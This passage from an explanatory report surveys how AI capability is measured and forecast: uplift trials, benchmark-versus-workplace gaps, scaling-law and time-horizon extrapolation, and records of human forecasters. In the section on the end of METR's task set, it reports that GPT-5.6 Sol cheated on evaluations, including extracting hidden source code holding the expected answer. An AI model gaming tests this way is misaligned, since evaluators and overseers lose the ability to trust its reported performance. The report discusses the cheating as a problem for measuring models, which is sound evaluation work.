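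Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis that combined all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. Its 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from some harm to a large benefit.

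The researchers had planned the trial for completion rates on the core tasks of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. As a result, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Its results make a very large benefit from the models unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

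Hong and colleagues suggest that, because experts write the questions, benchmarks overstate how much models help beginners. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

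### Evidence of wider ability

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can solve problems without known answers. Every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem has a solution that its writer already knew. An open problem has no published solution for a model to have memorised, although the model may have read about closely related work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and solved two of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

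A computer checked both proofs, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Astra's skill carried over from problems with known answers to problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, but only to a limited extent. It solved 2 of 68, which is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 1% to 10%, far below the 98% on Tier 4. Open problems are often much harder, however, so the low rate does not mean that Astra is worse than a professional mathematician.

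In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include computer-checked proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem is new or important, even when its Lean proof is correct. If most of the manuscripts hold up, they will be evidence of much broader mathematical ability than two solved problems are. They do not give a success rate, though, because a collection of finished papers leaves out failed attempts. The Erdős set is smaller, but its problems and budget were fixed in advance.

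A survey by METR (2026) also suggests large gains in ordinary work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times in March 2027. These estimates may be unreliable, because the programmers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower figures than any other group.

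Kwa (2026) uses code output, rather than opinions, to estimate how much coding agents help Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The GitHub data cast doubt on that assumption, because developers there wrote 17 times as many lines of code but made only 1.3 times as many releases. An AI company might make better use of its extra code, for example by running more experiments, but counting lines doesn't measure this.

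Epoch AI asked AI judges to estimate how long engineers' work with Codex would have taken without it. The results suggest that AI saves time, but Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit because engineers without AI would not have built all the same things. If an agent writes a tool in ten minutes that would take a person two days, and nobody would have spent two days on it, the gain is the value of the tool, not two days of work.

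Controlled experiments have found gains too. Becker and colleagues cite two in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on tasks set by the researchers. In the second experiment, the programmers wrote a simple web server, and the models' training data probably contained a lot of similar code. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier asked a similar agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to build and publish an iPhone app, and it succeeded without help. These results suggest that high scores carry over best to engineering tasks that have a clear goal and don't depend much on knowledge of an existing project.

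### Why benchmark scores and results at work differ

A gap between a score and a result at work can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Studies that support it | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Kirgis and colleagues; in part Hong and colleagues | Better models |
| Low reliability | Becker and colleagues; METR's maintainer study | Fewer errors, or cheaper checking |
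| Missing context | Becker and colleagues; METR's maintainer study | Access to project knowledge, and feedback |
| Human bottlenecks | Demirer and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | Faster review, or more skilled users |
| Old models in slow studies | METR's second trial | Repeating the study with current models |

Kirgis and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that agents can fail because they lack ability. Their agents had money and time left, working tools, and reviews that identified the main weaknesses, but they did not find a better approach. The cause is still uncertain, because the researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea. The agents using Opus 4.8 also tried each question only once, which is too few attempts to tell whether they would never succeed or would succeed occasionally.

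The maintainer study is better evidence for low reliability and missing context than for a lack of ability. A model that fixes a bug but ignores the project's style may only need to see the style guide. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the model the maintainers' comments and letting it try again. If the maintainers then accepted most of the revised changes, missing context would have been the main problem.

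Human bottlenecks can limit the benefit of a model even if it is as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. In the GitHub data, AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases. The laboratory trial concerns a different bottleneck, the user's skill, but supports this explanation less clearly because some of the models' answers were wrong regardless of who asked.

The age of the models weakens all the negative results, some more than others. The first programming trial used models from early 2025, and by the time of the follow-up trial, AI was probably saving the returning developers time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025. The newest model in the maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the work studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which has the near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Kirgis and colleagues tested the most recent models in these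 studies, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

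## Forecasts by extrapolation: scaling laws, joint indices and time horizons

Studies of AI at work take so long that developers have often replaced the models by the time the results come out. Anyone who wants to know what next year's models will do therefore has to forecast it. The simplest way is to extend the trend in past scores, but this is hard with a benchmark because its scores cannot exceed the maximum.

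### Why a bounded score is hard to extrapolate

Forecasters usually assume that the best score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. The score p rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. Its log-odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

rise in a straight line. They are −2.94 at 5%, 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%. If the record is 5% today and the log-odds rise by 0.4 a month, the record will reach 50% in about 7.4 months and 95% in about 14.7. At 0.2 a month, both times double.

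The two cases look much alike in the early months. After two months, the faster record is at 10.5% and the slower one at 7.3%, a difference of about three questions on a test of 100. Or suppose the best model in January solves 5 of 200 questions and the best one in April solves 10. The log-odds have risen by 0.24 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.60. The record would reach 50% about five months after April if the true rate were 0.60, but would never reach it if the rate were zero or below.

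The forecaster also has to guess the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### ARC-AGI-3 as it looked in May 2026

The record on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games, was 0.37% at launch in March 2026 and 0.50% at the beginning of May. A line through these two points rises by 0.30 in log-odds a month and gives about 2% for early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

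Even the 0.30 was not a real trend. ARC Prize had changed the scoring in between, and the March leader scored 0.40% under the new rules, which leaves a gap of 0.10 points between the two models. With 55 games in the set, completing the first level of one six-level game as efficiently as a person adds about 0.09 points, nearly the whole gap. GPT-5.5, which ARC Prize tested later, scored 0.4%, so a forecaster could just as well have concluded that scores were flat.

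A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in four and a half months is an increase of 5.8 in log-odds, or 1.3 a month. The records known in May gave no more reason to expect a monthly rise of 1.3 than one of 0.3 or zero.

The same method worked better once scores had risen from the bottom of the curve. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in late July, and a line through the April and July records gives about 75% for early September, which is 12 points too high. But this forecast covers only six weeks, and it is about 25 points too low if Astra's 99.9% in the other harness is counted.

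Early scores on a new test may therefore be almost useless for predicting later ones until much of the rise is over. Forecasters have also looked at the computing power used to train models, results on other benchmarks and the time people need for a task.

### Predicting scores from computing power

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Within a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, the log-odds of a benchmark score tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Owen (2024) fitted such curves to public models from many families. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) notes that these families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

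Their own method avoids this by estimating ability from easier benchmarks. In simplified form, it has two steps:

ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

log-odds of the score = β × ability + α

The values of θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all models on a given test. A forecaster who knows a model's results on the easier benchmarks can skip the first step, which helps because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their best models.

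Ruan and colleagues took 77 models from 21 families, fitted the curves to the 47 with the least compute, and predicted the scores of the other 30. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, these predictions were much better than those from compute alone, even where the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

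This success is consistent with the failure on ARC-AGI-3. Ruan and colleagues had dozens of models, and the easier benchmarks separated those models clearly even where the harder task did not. Their evidence on agents is much more limited, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

The method is also limited by the easier benchmarks it used, including GSM8K and HumanEval, which don't help rank models once they are saturated. A formula that converts one score into another also cannot be used to predict when a model with a given score will arrive.

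### Adding the date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried six ways to predict the scores of leading models. Some predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena or the main common factor in benchmark scores, and then used it to predict the score. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

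| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |

These are typical errors (root mean square) on a 100-point scale. Each test included few models that were among the best at release, so the differences between methods are uncertain. Still, release date predicted scores about as well as compute on its own and better when combined with a measure of ability, perhaps because the date also reflects improvements in training methods.

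Pimpale and colleagues then used date and Elo rating to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. They predicted that the best available harness would reach 87% in January 2026, up from about 62% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The record in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. The team had thought it might be too low, because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

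One reason may be that the team assumed a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI later found faulty tasks that may lower the ceiling to 83.6%, which is below the forecast.

### Testing compute-based forecasts on later models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* asks a narrower question, about the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of compute. For each of six benchmarks, it fits a curve that 98% of models should fall on or below:

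boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns log-odds back into a score, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

The study sorted models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point gap matters, because a share of 96% means that twice as many models beat the boundary as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute, so including compute helped only moderately. The tests stayed within the range of compute covered by the earlier models, so they show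 whether a boundary stays valid for a few months, but not whether it holds for larger training runs.

A further check used about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard. The old boundaries still held for most benchmarks, but not for the MATH problems. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on those problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Developers had found much better ways to train small models for mathematics, and some also used more training data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a broad knowledge test, the same estimate rose from 15% to 52%, even though the benchmark had looked stable because the errors over three-month periods were small.

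None of these methods escapes saturation, though they can help predict when it will come.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's joint model, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, replaces the single score with a scale that has no upper limit. Ho and colleagues give every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise as capability increases.

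As an example, two invented benchmarks could be an easy one with D = 0 and α = 2 and a hard one with D = 2 and α = 3.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 88.1% | 4.7% |
| B | 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| C | 3 | 99.8% | 95.3% |

Models B and C are less than 2 points apart on the easy benchmark and 45 points apart on the hard one. If we had only A's score on the easy benchmark and only C's score on the hard one, we could still compare A and C, provided that enough other models had scores on both benchmarks.

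The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the published scores. Adding 1 to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would halving every C and D while doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, a single answer can change the capability estimate a lot. Suppose B had taken only the easy benchmark, with 100 questions. Its estimated capability would be 1.95 with 98 right answers and 2.30 with 99. At the average rate of progress in the paper, that difference corresponds to nearly eight months.

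### The forecasts of the joint model

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). If that trend continued, it would reach about 4.4 in October 2028, which would take three more improvements as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

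To check the method, they made a forecast using only the data available in September 2024. It slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because the first reasoning models came out just after that date. They Chose the date for that reason, which makes this a hard test, but it is only one test.

They also searched for changes of pace and found one around April 2024, when the annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69. Such a finding may be a false positive, because the search also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

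Progress may have sped up again since then, at least at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute.

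In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The public models' scores could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. An outside forecaster, who has only the public scores, might therefore miss a change of pace for months. If the leading models as a whole had doubled their pace of improvement in late 2025, they would reach the level forecast for October 2028 about a year and a half early.

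### What the joint model could have said about ARC-AGI-3

Converting a forecast of the index into a forecast for a single benchmark requires knowing that benchmark's difficulty and slope, which were not known for ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026. A score of 0.50% fixes only the product α × (C − D), at −5.29, and many combinations of slope and difficulty give that product.

| Slope α | Distance to a score of 50% | Time needed at 0.55 a year |
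|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.65 | 4.8 years |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.6 years |
| 12 | 0.44 | 10 months |

The record passed 50% in less than five months. Ho and colleagues had warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly all models score close to zero. They suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better in some cases. For ARC-AGI-3, that would have given about 2%.

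The rise to 62.7% would have needed a slope of about 28 if general capability had kept its earlier pace. It seems more likely that skill at these games grew much faster than skills did on average. Models with similar scores on the older ARC puzzles later differed by up to 95 points on ARC-AGI-3, so one number cannot describe them well.

The single number explains more of the variation in scores on benchmarks with many results, reaching 71% on those with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Even on these benchmarks, it doesn't capture how models specialise. For example, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

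The index itself has no ceiling, but it can place a new model accurately only if some benchmark is still hard for that model. Epoch AI can postpone saturation by adding harder tests, but the difficulty of each new test can't be estimated well from its early scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, giving the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

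Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. It would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

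In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling times in METR (2026) vary with the task set and the first year of data. The last column shows the horizon that each doubling time on the new tasks implies for a model released a year after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year later |
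|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

The first row hardly changes because METR kept the old values for the oldest models instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the line steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR believes the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

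The choice of starting year matters even more. A forecaster who believes that progress sped up permanently in 2024 will use a doubling time of 89 days, and one who thinks the speed-up is temporary will use 196. After one year their forecasts differ by a factor of almost five.

The standard method also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

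This may account for part of the rapid growth since 2023, because horizons crossed that easy stretch in those years, but it cannot account for all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Both horizons are beyond the easy stretch, and the increase equals one doubling every three and a half to four months.

### The end of the task set

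A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only as far as its tasks allow. The expansion raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, METR (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

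The difficulty here is that nearly all the results lie at the top of the curve, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 all the scores lay at the bottom. Suppose a model solves 18 of 20 four-hour tasks and 16 of 20 sixteen-hour tasks. Extending the curve through these results gives a 50% horizon of about 171 hours. If the model solved 15 of the sixteen-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be 64 hours, and if it solved 17, the horizon would be about 2,900 hours.

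Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate can depend on a handful of doubtful results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
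|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so the choice of rule changes the estimate by as much as 13 months of progress at the fastest published rate, or two and a half years at the slowest. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR was therefore using the trend to interpret a measurement at the limit of the task set, and a measurement interpreted this way cannot also be used to test the trend.

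METR has since updated its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results in November for abilities that matter to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These allow the time horizon to measure more capable models, as harder benchmarks do for Epoch AI's index. But the cost keeps rising, because measuring how long people take on a task of several weeks requires paying them for several weeks of work.

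### From a general trend to a particular ability

The new tasks also show that an average can obscure large differences between tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can grade. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A forecast of the time horizon for gradable tasks is little evidence of how either ability will progress. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

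The same applies to work inside AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real OpenAI research tasks that AI could do with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the popular charts overstate both current ability and its growth. He uses little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found an acceleration, and five months is a short period for judging a growth rate. But the comparison is a fair objection to reading a forecast of METR's horizon as a forecast of how much research AI will do by itself.

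An extrapolation can also be far too low for a particular ability. One research team measured how well models solve tasks without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that the 50% horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so even the low end is above the forecast for 2028. The range is wide because Astra had nearly saturated that set of tasks as well.

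## Forecasts by people: contests, expert panels and the ARC-AGI predictions

A fitted curve uses only past scores. People can also consider new training methods, how quickly models saturated earlier benchmarks, and rumours about the next model, so they might forecast better. Checking this requires forecasts recorded before the results, preferably with a date and a probability.

### How to score a forecast

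Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) is a question on a public forecasting site about the winning score in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest. Seventeen people assigned probabilities to eight score ranges. The contest winner scored 24%.

| Winning score | Crowd's probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 10% to 15% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 15% to 20% | 13% | 0.0169 |
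| 20% to 30% (correct) | 54% | 0.2116 |
| 30% to 45% | 28% | 0.0784 |
| 45% to 65% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 65% to 85% | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 85% or more | 1% | 0.0001 |

The last column applies the Brier formula, (p − y)², to each range, with y equal to 1 only for the correct one. The errors add up to a score of 0.31, compared with 0.88 for a forecast that gives each range the same 12.5%. (On a yes/no question, this version gives twice the score of the simpler one described earlier, because it counts both answers.)

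The Brier score does not account for how far apart the ranges are. If the crowd had put its 28% on "85% or more" and 1% on "30% to 45%", its score would have been the same, although that forecast is clearly worse.

Calibration is measured over many forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and about 80% of her 80% credible intervals contain the result. A calibrated forecaster can still be not very useful, for example if she gives every day the average chance of rain. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well she tells wet days from dry ones.

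### Surprises in language and mathematics, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, their answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming.

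Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, ran a forecasting contest in 2021. He recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. They predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
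| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic and professional subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Measured in log-odds, the score on MATH rose almost four times as much as the forecasters had expected, and the score on MMLU almost twice as much. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH.

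Some of this overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might have affected his MMLU forecast, but that the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for the 2026 score.

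Researchers published the 50.3% result on MATH on the day the question resolved. A deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasters' error smaller, but they would have understood the pace of progress about equally well.

The forecasters had little evidence. Only a few models had been tested on MATH, and the MATH paper had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. But a similar jump had already happened on LAMBADA, an older language test, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who started from such cases would have considered a high score more likely, even without knowing which method would produce it.

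Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. This was a clear improvement, but two results near the middle cannot establish that he was well calibrated, because a forecaster who gives very wide distributions will also see most results land near the middle.

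AI Impacts repeated its survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The experts expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached these milestones within months. Although forecasts of the two benchmarks were better, experts in general evidently did not foresee what the models would soon be able to do.

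### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear policy. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

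| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are far from independent, since one improvement in language models could raise all four results. The superforecasters' record is therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen.

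Although the superforecasters gave low probabilities on the AI questions, they were about as accurate as the domain experts across all the resolved questions, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend.

That comparison makes the simple rules look better than they are, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule of "no change" does well on both. The same rule would have done very badly on MATH, so the tournament gives no reason to prefer it for forecasting AI benchmarks, though it shows how hard it is for people to improve on a trend.

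The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors that differ between people, but nearly everyone had made the same mistake about AI.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. General pessimism about new technology therefore doesn't explain why the forecasters underestimated progress in AI.

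Both groups may have underestimated AI scores partly because they underestimated how much developers would spend on training. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence, writing in 2023, expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people around the start of that year. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI. They also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. The last column below covers the 111 to 149 people per question who gave a valid 80% credible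 interval.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
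| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because there were only five results. The 684 intervals are far from independent tests, since a Cybench result much closer to 62% would have fallen within nearly all the intervals for that benchmark. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, and the 81% may be based on the old figure.

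Forecasts were too high for some benchmarks and too low for others. Scores on Cybench rose 20 points more than the median forecast. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a security test, because these would suggest that their models could carry out dangerous attacks.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters predicted too high a score. They reasoned that companies trained hard for this test and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and doubts that faulty tasks held the scores down. But all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the tasks, and the median forecast for a single model was slightly higher than that. OpenAI's audit also found more faults than Epoch AI had assumed. A lower maximum achievable score therefore probably explains at least part of the shortfall.

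A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above its estimated maximum score of about 1.82. That limit is the average of the estimated maximums for its seven tasks.

The FrontierMath forecasts show how strongly one announcement can change people's predictions. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. After OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3, the median was about 10% above the eventual result. Epoch AI's own tests of o3 later gave at most 18.7%, so the later forecasters had probably started from too high a figure. Epoch AI's analyst had also been too optimistic. In May 2025, he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he had thought 75% a reasonable forecast because about three quarters of the problems were labelled undergraduate or graduate level. Those labels poorly predicted which problems a model could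 solve.

Revenue was harder to predict than most of the scores. The survey used an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions provide only weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. OpenAI also set the risk levels itself, so forecasters had to predict its decisions as well as its models' abilities.

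### A standing panel of experts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a large group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters. The questions cover events up to 2040 and beyond, so few have resolved, but models have already performed better than some of the panel's forecasts.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the tougher of the two refreshed programming tests. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The final result for 2026 must be at least 33%, because the question counts the highest score on any edition of the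 test.

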